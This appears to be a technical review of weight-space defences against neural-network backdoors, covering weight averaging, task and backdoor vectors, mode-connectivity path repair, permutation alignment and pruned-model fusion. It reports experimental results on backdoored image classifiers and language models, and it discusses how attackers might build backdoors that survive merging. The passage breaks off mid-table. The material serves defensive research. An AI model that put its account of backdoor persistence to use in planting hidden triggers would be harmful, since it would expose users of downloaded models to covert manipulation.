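# Assumptions and failure conditions of weight-space backdoor repair

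## How weight-space repair works and the six premises it rests on

Weight-space backdoor repair is a group of methods for removing hidden malicious behaviour from a neural network by combining its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of other networks. Two networks with the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes) have matching lists of weights, so anyone who has both can compute a third network from them, for instance by averaging each weight with its counterpart. People who download models from public repositories can use these methods even though they rarely have the original training data and do not know what behaviour, if any, somebody has hidden in the model. However, the methods rest on several assumptions, and an attacker who knows them can try to break the weakest one.

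### Backdoors, triggers and two measurements

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a visual pattern, a word or a way of phrasing a sentence. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of American street signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than one percentage point. They used data poisoning, which meant adding images with the trigger and the wrong label to the training set and then training the classifier as usual.

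A customer who buys or downloads such a classifier will probably test it. Gu and colleagues assume that the customer measures its accuracy on held-out labelled pictures and accepts the model if the accuracy is high enough. None of those pictures has a Post-it on it, so the backdoored model passes.

Researchers therefore report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Suppose a sign classifier labels 930 of 1,000 trigger-free photographs correctly and labels 196 of 200 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. Its clean accuracy is 93% and its ASR is 98%. A good repair keeps clean accuracy about the same and lowers the ASR to that of a model without the backdoor. That ASR is often above zero, because a model without the backdoor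 also makes mistakes, and some of them happen to match the attacker's chosen output.

Only somebody who knows the trigger can measure the ASR. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor, but a defender doesn't. According to *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a defender usually has full access to the weights of the downloaded models, perhaps 20 to 50 clean examples per class, and no poisoned examples. The defender may have as few as two models to work with, either of which may be compromised.

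### Weight averaging

Averaging weights began as a way to raise accuracy. Practitioners commonly fine-tune a large pretrained model, which means training it a little further on data for a particular task. They do this many times with different settings and keep only the best result. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights of the fine-tuned models instead. With one large image model, an average of selected versions scored 90.94% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 90.78% for the best single version. The gain is small, but it is surprising that averaging worked at all, because a neural network's error varies so irregularly with its weights. Their explanation was that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often lie in a single region of low error.

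Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose merging as a way to clean a backdoored model. Let $W_p$ be the weights of the suspect model and $W_1, \dots, W_{n-1}$ the weights of its partner models, the other models that the defender brings in for the repair. The repaired weights are the plain mean,

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_p + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\right),$$

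which the defender computes parameter by parameter. There is no retraining, and the result is one model of the original size.

To see why this might remove a backdoor, it helps to separate what fine-tuning changed from what was there before. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model it started from, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. A merged model is then the base model plus a weighted sum of task vectors,

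$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \tau_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the merging coefficient, the factor that multiplies a task vector before it goes into the merged model. One task vector with a coefficient of 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. If all $n$ models share a base and every coefficient is $1/n$, the formula reduces to the plain mean above. That is how *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) sets up weight averaging when testing a new attack against it.

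A backdoor can have a vector of its own. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define it as the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Call it $b$. Now imagine an idealised case in which every model has learned the same skill through the same change of weights, $s$, while the suspect alone also carries the backdoor. Its task vector is $s + b$ and each partner's is $s$. The mean of the $n$ models is

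$$\theta_0 + \frac{(s+b) + (n-1)s}{n} = \theta_0 + s + \frac{b}{n}.$$

The skill keeps its full strength because every model contributes it, while the backdoor keeps only $1/n$ of its strength, or one sixth with six models.

Real models depart from this algebra in two ways. First, separate fine-tuning runs on the same data do not produce the same $s$. Pawlak and colleagues measured cosine similarities of roughly 0.54 to 0.56 between task vectors for the same dataset, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Second, a network's output is not proportional to its weights, so a backdoor at a sixth of its strength need not have a sixth of its ASR, and might work fully or not at all. The algebra gives a reason to try averaging, but only experiments can show how much it helps.

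Arora and colleagues ran that experiment mainly on BERT, a small language model from Google, which they fine-tuned on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. They made one benign model and five backdoored ones, each by a different published attack. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, and the attacker's chosen output was always "negative". For the attack they list as BadNet, a text version of the street-sign backdoor, the trigger was a handful of rare words. Averaging all six models cut the ASR of this attack from 100% to 12.7%, and the clean accuracy of the average was 93.0%, slightly above the 92.5% of the BadNet model on its own. The other four backdoors weakened in the same average:

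| Attack | Kind of trigger | ASR with no defence | ASR after averaging six models | ASR of the benign model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | rare words | 100.0% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | a fixed sentence | 100.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | an unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | many words skewed towards one label | 81.5% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

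The benign model's "ASR" in the last column is a rough floor for any repair, because even a benign model misclassifies some positive reviews as negative, and probably more of them once a trigger has garbled the sentence. The 47.5% for BITE is only about six points above that floor. The largest gap is for LWS, at more than ten points.

The partners did not have to be clean. When Arora and colleagues left out the benign model and averaged only the five backdoored ones, the BadNet ASR was still just 17.3%. The number of partners mattered more, since a single partner, even a benign one, left the ASR at 59.3%. They attribute this to each backdoor becoming a minority pattern among the averaged models. This is the $b/n$ argument, with the added point that five different backdoors do not reinforce one another. The need for partners has since come to look like the method's main drawback. Li and colleagues,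 some of whom also worked on the original study, now put the usual requirement at three to six closely related models, which they consider a heavy burden on defenders.

### Path repair

Averaging the weights of two models gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, and for some pairs of models that midpoint is useless. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two VGG-16 image classifiers from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At the midpoint between the two networks, the test error reached 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Researchers call such a rise in error between two good models a loss barrier. Garipov and colleagues also trained a curved path between the same two networks along which the error stayed almost flat.

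The curve they used, and which path repair took over, is the quadratic Bezier curve

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two given models, the endpoints. The formula gives $w_1$ at $t = 0$ and $w_2$ at $t = 1$. Training changes only $\theta$, a third set of weights as large as either model. $\theta$ bends the path away from the straight line between the endpoints, most strongly in the middle. At $t = 0.5$ the mixture is 25% $w_1$, 50% $\theta$ and 25% $w_2$. At $t = 0.1$ it is 81% $w_1$, 18% $\theta$ and 1% $w_2$.

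Training looks for a $\theta$ that makes the loss $\ell$, the usual measure of a model's error during training, low on average along the whole curve:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\big[\ell(\phi_\theta(t))\big].$$

At each training step, one draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1, computes the network at that point on the curve, runs it on a batch of data, and updates $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The endpoints stay fixed. Because $\theta$ is multiplied by $2t(1-t)$ in the mixture, its updates are scaled by the same factor, so points near an endpoint have little influence on the final $\theta$.

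Garipov and colleagues were interested in the shape of the loss and in combining the predictions of several networks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used the curve for repair. Their endpoints were backdoored models, and they trained the curve on a small set of clean examples, which a defender might plausibly have. The defender then deploys a model from the interior of the curve. The loss does not refer to triggers because the defender does not know them. Training keeps the error on clean inputs low all along the curve but does not constrain the response to triggered inputs, which the defender hopes will disappear.

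In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues stamped a small white block on the corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as one target class, and trained two VGG networks on the result. One network had 85% clean accuracy and an ASR above 99%, and the other had 87% and 98%. The researchers then used 2,500 clean images to train a curve between these two backdoored networks, without using a clean network. The model at $t = 0.1$ on the curve had 88% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.1%.

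Simple fine-tuning of a backdoored network on the same 2,500 images gave 84% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.5%, so on this task the curve preserved four more points of accuracy but removed hardly any more of the backdoor. The curve's advantage was clearer on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. With only 250 clean images, fine-tuning a ResNet (another common type of image network) left an ASR of 63%, while the curve left 4.3% at the same clean accuracy of 89%. Zhao and colleagues also found that a large change to the weights is not enough by itself to remove the backdoor. When they added random noise on the scale of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 endpoints, clean accuracy fell to between 21% and 24% and the ASR stayed above 90%.

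The defender still has to choose $t$. A model too close to an endpoint is nearly the backdoored one, while clean accuracy tends to fall towards the middle of the curve. On curves between untampered networks, Zhao and colleagues usually found the worst model around $t = 0.5$. They reported different values of $t$ for different cases, including 0.1 for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for the ResNet on SVHN and 0.7 for a VGG network on SVHN. They could plot the ASR along each curve, which a defender cannot do in practice.

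Their method also has a version for a defender with a single suspect model, who fine-tunes a copy of it on the clean data and then trains a curve between the original and the copy. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe path repair in this one-model form in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. They re-tested it on CIFAR-10 against a wider range of attacks, with mixed results. Against the old BadNet attack with 5% of the data poisoned, it cut the ASR from 89% to 7.6%. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture, at the same poisoning rate, the ASR stayed at 99%. The 1.1% result from 2020 is best read as proof that the idea can work on one early kind of backdoor.

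### Merging as a defence and merging to combine skills

Most papers on attacks against model merging are about merging to combine several abilities in one model, rather than the repair that Arora and colleagues proposed. Task vectors became popular because they make such combinations possible. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an image model for eight different tasks, including reading traffic signs and recognising makes of car, and added the task vectors together. Models built from two of the vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. Someone who wants a combined model can download a fine-tuned model for each task and merge them, and an attacker can publish one of the models they download.

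This is the situation in *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), the first attack designed for merging, and in *RogueMerge* (2026), which extends such attacks to large language models across six tasks and six merging algorithms. The attacker supplies one model and hopes the merged model will obey the trigger. The person who merges picks the coefficients. Pawlak and colleagues call this the multi-task scenario. In their single-task scenario, all the models have learned the same task and differ only in such things as random seeds and training settings. A defender who averages models as Arora and colleagues do is in the single-task scenario, or close to it.

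The distinction affects how strong the backdoor is after merging. When every partner has the suspect's skill, the defender can shrink the suspect's task vector to $1/n$ and lose little, because the partners supply the same skill. In a mix of eight different specialists, shrinking the car specialist's task vector also weakens the ability to recognise cars, so people who combine skills tend to use larger coefficients. According to Zhang and colleagues, the common choice for models from different domains is 0.3 however many models there are, while $1/n$ gives better results for models from the same domain. With six models, the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.17, so the backdoor is added at nearly twice the strength when the domains differ. This fits the judgement of Pawlak and colleagues that a durable backdoor is harder to build in the single-task scenario.

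So results from one setting may not carry over to the other. An attack that succeeds against a merged generalist may still fail against an average of six models for the same task. Conversely, the 12.7% on SST-2 does not show that a generalist merged from strangers' specialist models is safe. According to *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), researchers have built only a few defences for that setting.

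### The six premises

Neither founding paper sets out its assumptions as a list. Put together, the argument for weight-space repair needs the following.

1. The suspect model and its partners can be combined into a single working model.
2. Dilution removes the backdoor before it removes the skill that the defender wants to keep.
3. The partners do not share the suspect's backdoor.
4. The attacker did not build the backdoor to survive averaging.
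5. A path trained on clean data leaves the backdoor behind, even when the attacker expects the defender to train one.
6. The defender can find a repaired point that is still useful.

Averaging depends on all of these except premise 5. Path repair depends on premises 1, 5 and 6. It worked without premise 3 in the experiment of Zhao and colleagues, where both networks had learned the same trigger from the same poisoned images. That would have been close to the worst case for plain averaging, because if every model contains $b$, the mean also contains $b$ at full strength.

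## Can the models be combined? Architecture, hidden-unit order and loss barriers

Because averaging works weight by weight, each layer must have the same shape in the suspect model and in every partner. Arora and colleagues note that their method is limited to partners with the same base architecture and the same kind of output as the suspect. For example, the last layer of a film-review classifier with two outputs cannot be averaged with that of a news classifier with four. Corresponding outputs must also have the same meaning. If the first output means "negative" in one model and "offensive" in the other, the averaged output has no clear meaning.

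The training data may differ, however. Arora and colleagues averaged backdoored SST-2 models with clean sentiment models trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and Amazon product reviews. Clean accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 92.0% in every combination, compared with about 92.4% for the backdoored models alone.

The models averaged together in these experiments shared a starting point as well as an architecture, so the experiments relied on more than the stated requirements. All the BERT models started from the same published pretrained weights. For two larger language models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, Arora and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a few small added matrices and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Two BERTs pretrained separately would also have the same architecture, but averaging them would probably fail because their hidden units would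 be in different orders.

### Two identical networks with a useless average

A hidden unit is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes and passes on. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2),$$

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its incoming weights $W$ and output weights $v$ are on the left below. On the right is a copy with the two hidden units swapped.

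$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; v_A = (1, -1) \qquad\qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; v_B = (-1, 1)$$

The copy computes $-\mathrm{relu}(x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1)$, which is the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights gives output weights of $(0, 0)$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input, even though the original and the copy made no errors.

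The damage grows gradually along the line between them. For the input $(3, 1)$ the correct output is 2. A quarter of the way from A to B the output is 0.5, halfway it is 0, and at three quarters it is 0.5 again. If the loss is the squared error, it goes from 0 to 2.25 to 4, then back to 2.25 and 0. The loss barrier is the height of this hill. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa define it in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) as

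$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda \Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\Theta_A) + L(\Theta_B)\big),$$

where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the weights of two models with about the same loss. In the example the barrier is 4.

Hidden units can be reordered in the same way in any layer of a large network, provided that the next layer's weights are reordered to match. This property is called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{35160}$ equivalent orderings for a VGG16 network. The ordering that a training run reaches depends on its random start. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a naive average of independently trained networks usually performs very poorly because their units are ordered differently, so averaging mixes unrelated features. This would also explain the 90% error that Garipov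 and colleagues found halfway between their two image classifiers.

### Why a shared base usually avoids the problem

Two models are linearly mode connected if there is almost no loss barrier along the straight line between their weights. *Mode Combinability* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with first demonstrating this in 2020, for networks trained from the same initial weights. Models fine-tuned from one base have an even more favorable starting point, because each hidden unit initially has the same function in every copy. A short run with small weight changes is unlikely to make units swap positions. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) reports no evidence of permutation between the weights of models from the same pretrained base.

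A shared base doesn't guarantee that models can be averaged. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues in which linear connectivity sometimes failed between fine-tuned models. A model's publisher can also deliberately reorder its hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but ruins a naive average. This would sabotage the repair but wouldn't get a backdoor through it, because the defender would notice the averaged model failing on ordinary inputs.

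Models built from the same base as the suspect model are easy to average with it, but if the base is poisoned, they may all carry the same backdoor. Independently trained models are less likely to share the backdoor, but averaging them with the suspect model fails. A reliable way to put the units of two networks in the same order would therefore help defenders a lot.

### Putting the units in order

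Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the units of most networks found by ordinary training can remove any loss barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three methods for finding the right order.

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. It needs no data. The exact problem is computationally intractable for deeper networks, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.
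- The third method trains the permutation to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results at a much higher computing cost.

In the toy example, weight matching would pair the units in A and B that have incoming weights $(1, 0)$. It would swap B's units back, and the average would then be perfect.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On ImageNet the barrier shrank by 67%. On CIFAR-10, networks of normal width (the number of units per layer) still had a barrier after weight matching, and it vanished only when Ainsworth and colleagues made the layers much wider. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that the width must increase by a factor of 32 for a ResNet-20 and 4 for a VGG-16. This is a serious restriction because a defender can't choose the width of the suspect model.

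Ito and colleagues also found that at such widths the reordering may be unnecessary. Without alignment, the midpoint between two VGG-11 networks at 16 times the normal width lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the width, the loss was 2.7 points. Weight matching increased these losses to 7.0 and 5.1 points. Their explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, a system that runs both networks and averages their outputs. This helps clean accuracy but may not help repair. If the same holds for triggered inputs, averaging a backdoored and a clean network blends a wrong answer with a right one, and the result will tend to match whichever network is more confident.

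Ainsworth and colleagues constructed an artificial set of weights for which no reordering of hidden units removes the loss barrier. They stress that ordinary training does not seem to produce such weights. This is reassuring when partners are honest, but an attacker could publish weights that ordinary training did not produce.

### Transformers and models of different width

The networks above are mostly older types of image classifier. Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models, have more ways to compute the same function with different weights. For example, an attention head compares "queries" with "keys" by multiplying them together, so doubling all the queries and halving all the keys changes the weights but not the result. One can also rotate the internal coordinate system that the layers use to pass information along, as long as every layer is adjusted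 to match, and reordering the units cannot undo that rotation.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for these symmetries. Their learned matching starts from weight matching, then trains the reorderings and the rotation to lower the mixed model's loss. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both models instead of one and used much larger public models. The rows below list loss barriers, the first two from Theus and colleagues and the other three from Li and Shen.

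| Pair of models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Learned matching of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Small GPT-2-style language models | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | not tested |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
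| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9, so a barrier of 6.5 means that the unaligned mixture predicts about as poorly as random guessing. Weight matching, the method that needs no data, did not lower the barrier for the large vision transformers and lowered it little or not at all for the two Pythia pairs. Learned matching lowered it far more, but it needs data and training. Li and Shen describe the remaining barrier of 0.18 for the smaller Pythia models as near zero, but it corresponds to about 20% higher perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

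The method also works better for some model families than others. Li and Shen report that the barrier stayed low for Pythia even at 6.9 billion weights, but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. They suggest training data, initialisation and optimisation as possible reasons. So a defender cannot tell from a model's size whether alignment will work, but can check afterwards with a small clean test set.

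Models of different widths can sometimes be combined. Theus and colleagues trained vision transformers whose internal vectors had 256 and 512 entries. A narrow model can be rewritten in the wider coordinate system without changing its function, so that the two models have matching shapes. The loss rose near the narrow model on the line between them, but learned matching still found mixtures without a barrier closer to the wide one. A defender who suspects the narrow model would want a mixture closer to the wide one anyway. However, the approach has only been shown for this kind of mismatch. Li and Shen restrict their method to models with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenisation (how a language model cuts text into pieces), and regard anything beyond that as an open challenge.

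Alignment also does not remove the requirement that the models share a task. *Deep Model Merging* warns that models trained for different tasks may have learned different features, so a unit in one model may have no counterpart in the other. For specialists fine-tuned from the same base, *Model Merging* (2026) identifies interference between tasks, rather than the geometry, as the main difficulty.

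### Why a trained curve can do without alignment

Path repair avoids most of this. Zhao and colleagues joined independently trained networks without reordering anything, and the toy example shows how this can be possible. Suppose both networks have a third hidden unit with an output weight of zero. This unit doesn't affect the output, so its incoming weights can be changed freely until it computes $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$. The output weight of 1 can then be shifted gradually from the first unit to the third. The first unit now has an output weight of zero, so it can take over $\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ from the second in the same way. Finally, the second unit takes over $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ from the third. The first two units have then swapped functions, and the network has computed the correct function at every step.

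A straight line cannot make these detours. A quadratic Bezier curve has only one bend and could not follow this route either, but a large network has spare capacity and many possible routes, and training has to find only one $\theta$ that keeps the loss low. Ito and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that greater width makes such curved paths easier to find.

Path repair needs data to train the curve. Zhao and colleagues found that a curve between two untampered VGG16 networks lost at most 5 points of accuracy compared with the endpoints when trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and up to 10 points when trained on 1,000. Path repair also still requires models of equal shape, because a curve, like an average, combines them weight by weight.

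### A defence that fuses a model with its own pruned copy

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an alignment method directly against backdoors. Its two-stage defence starts from a single backdoored image classifier and needs neither a partner model nor any real data.

In the first stage, the defender looks for the units that carry the backdoor. They generate images of random noise with random labels and train the model to get them wrong, for 20 steps in the standard setting. Then they measure how much each unit's weights have changed. Lin and colleagues had noticed that the units that change most in this training also tend to change most when the model is trained to forget actual poisoned images. The defender deletes the top-ranking units from a copy of the model. Deleting between 5% and 25% of them worked in a test with the BadNets attack. The copy usually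 loses the backdoor, but also a lot of accuracy.

The second stage repairs the copy with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here the material is the function of the units in the pruned copy, and the cost of a move is the distance between two units' weights. Every unit of the copy supplies an equal share. Each position in the original model receives a share proportional to its suspicion score from the first stage, so the most suspicious positions receive the most clean material. The defender does this layer by layer and then takes a weighted average,

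$$\theta^* = \lambda\, \tilde\theta_{\text{pruned}} + (1-\lambda)\, \theta_{\text{backdoored}},$$

where $\tilde\theta_{\text{pruned}}$ is the copy after transport. In the same BadNets test, values of $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.8 worked.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet with 10% of the training data poisoned. They used CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The triggers range from a patch in the corner (BadNets) and a faint overlay (Blended) to changes that differ from image to image (Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet).

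| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.3% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 93.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 90.7% | 86.5% | 98.3% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LF | 93.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 92.9% | 85.3% | 97.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 93.4% | 90.6% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
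| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 91.3% | 88.1% | 89.7% | 10.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 56.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-aware | 57.5% | 51.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SSBA | 55.2% | 54.2% | 97.7% | 3.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Trojan | 55.9% | 53.9% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 56.8% | 55.6% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 67.2% | 66.8% | 87.4% | 0.0% |
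| CIFAR-100 | Input-aware | 65.2% | 59.6% | 98.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SSBA | 69.1% | 66.9% | 97.2% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 64.0% | 62.9% | 97.7% | 8.2% |

On average, the ASR fell by 93.7 points and clean accuracy by 3.0. Lin and colleagues count a defence as successful if the ASR ends below 20% and accuracy falls by less than 10 points. By that standard, their defence succeeded in all 16 cases, while the best of six rivals succeeded in 10, even though that rival could use 5% of the clean data. The standard is generous, since it counts the SSBA case on CIFAR-10 as a success even though the error rate on clean images rose from 7% to 15%.

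It is tempting to read these results as evidence that alignment makes averaging safe, but the alignment here does a different job from the one in *Git Re-Basin*. The pruned copy comes from the suspect itself, so its remaining units are already in the right order and there is no permutation to undo. Lin and colleagues also ran the method on CIFAR-10 without the transport step, and without any fusion at all:

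| Attack | Pruned copy alone: accuracy / ASR | Plain average: accuracy / ASR | Average after transport: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

The plain average kept accuracy high but left the BadNets backdoor largely intact. The backdoor's units were present in the original and missing from the copy, so averaging weakened them, but not enough to disable BadNets. Transport helps by filling those units' positions with something else, but it has to target the right positions. When Lin and colleagues gave every position an equal or random share, the defence no longer worked reliably. Its success therefore seems to depend mostly on the suspicion scores, which rely on a correlation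 observed in known attacks that a new attack might not show.

### Does alignment also line up the backdoors?

Aligning a suspect model with an independently trained partner matches every hidden unit in the suspect to one in the partner, including the units that carry the backdoor. If the partner is clean, the backdoor units are matched to unrelated units, and averaging should weaken them. If the partner has the same backdoor, a good alignment may match the backdoor units to each other, and the average would then preserve the backdoor. A misaligned average would have disrupted it, along with the rest of the model's behaviour.

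It is hard to guess which alignment methods would do this. Activation matching on clean data may have too little signal to match units that respond mainly to the trigger, because they barely activate on clean inputs. Weight matching doesn't use data, so it could pair these units if their weights are similar. No published experiment seems to measure this. A simple test would be to train two networks from different random starts on the same poisoned data, align them, and compare the ASR of their average with that of a pair trained on different triggers. At normal widths, the remaining loss barrier would make the result hard to interpret, since general damage to the averaged network can also lower its ASR.

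The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who use misalignment as a defence. They found that when a backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned copy lie in the same low-loss region, the backdoor still works in the models along a curve between them. They therefore reorder the copy's units to match the original's as little as possible, which does not change what the copy computes, and use clean data to train a curve between the two models. In their example of a CIFAR-10 network with an SSBA backdoor, the loss on triggered images then rose sharply along the curve. Because this also reduced clean accuracy somewhat, they train another curve from the resulting model back to the original, this time with the units aligned.

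This concerns a model and its own copy rather than two unrelated models, but it suggests that alignment can preserve a backdoor as well as a skill. It also fits the results so far for path repair, which worked well between two independently trained networks but failed against the blended trigger when the second endpoint was only a fine-tuned copy of the first. A loss barrier between the models makes averaging fail, but it may help path repair remove the backdoor.

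## Does averaging dilute an ordinary backdoor enough?

The second premise is that averaging weakens the backdoor until it stops working while leaving the skill intact. This section tests that premise against attackers who poisoned their training data in the usual way, without planning for merging. These attackers are the easiest to defend against by averaging, but the result still depends heavily on which models the defender averages and how many.

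### A toy calculation

Take a positive film review that contains a trigger, and let the margin be the model's score for the attacker's label, "negative", minus its score for the correct label. The backdoor works if the margin is above zero. Suppose that a clean model gives a margin of −4, a backdoored one gives +6, and the margin of an average changes in proportion to the backdoored model's share $c$:

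$$m(c) = -4 + 10c.$$

Averaging with one partner halves the backdoor's strength ($c = 1/2$), but the margin is still +1, so the backdoor survives and the label does not change. With two partners, $c = 1/3$ and the margin is about −0.7, so the backdoor fails. The margin crosses zero at $c = 0.4$.

Real reviews differ in how clearly positive they are, so the backdoor flips them at different shares. If the clean margins are spread evenly between −2 and −8 and the backdoor still adds $10c$, it flips 50% of the reviews at $c = 1/2$, 22% at $c = 1/3$ and none at $c = 1/6$. The ASR therefore falls steeply as $c$ decreases, but not all at once. Experiments show a similar pattern. Pawlak and colleagues added backdoor vectors to a clean image model at increasing strength, and the ASR rose sharply while clean accuracy stayed level. Even an attack built for merging, in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor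 Unalignment against Large Language Models*, had an ASR of at least 87.5% in averages of two or three models but 0% with seven.

Three quantities in the formula can vary. More partners reduce the share $c$, different partners can change the clean margin of −4, and different training can change the backdoor's effect of 10.

### Where the linear picture stops being reliable

The calculation assumes that averaging the weights of two networks also averages their outputs. *From Parameters to Feature Space* gives a bound on how wrong this can be for two models fine-tuned from the same base. If the second model has share $\alpha$, the gap between the averaged model's features (its internal values) and the average of the two models' features is at most

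$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two models' weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the features curve along the line between them. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance between the models allows four times the error. It is also largest at $\alpha = 1/2$, which is exactly the case of a suspect and one partner. The toy formula is therefore least trustworthy where a defender with few models most needs it.

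Li and colleagues offer some reassurance. If fine-tuning changes two successive layers from $W_1$ and $W_2$ to $W_1 + \Delta W_1$ and $W_2 + \Delta W_2$, and nothing non-linear lies between them, their product is

$$W_2W_1 + \big(W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1\big) + \Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1.$$

Halving both changes halves the bracket but quarters the last term, so a large last term would make the linear approximation inaccurate. In the attention layers of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, they found that the last term was less than 4% of the size of the bracket. This compares whole matrices, so a term that is small overall could still matter for the rare inputs that contain a trigger. The comparison also leaves out the non-linear steps between layers. Pawlak and colleagues, whose method also assumes additivity, list this assumption as a limitation and expect it to hold for large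 models with extensive pretraining.

### The number of partners

Li and colleagues tested averaging as a baseline for their own defence, which swaps whole modules between models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with 20% of the data poisoned, and each backdoored model alone had an ASR of at least 96%. The table shows how much of the BadNet backdoor remained after averaging. The last average in the table is from Arora and colleagues, who used the same architecture and dataset.

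| Averaged with the BadNet model | Share $c$ | BadNet ASR |
|---|---|---|
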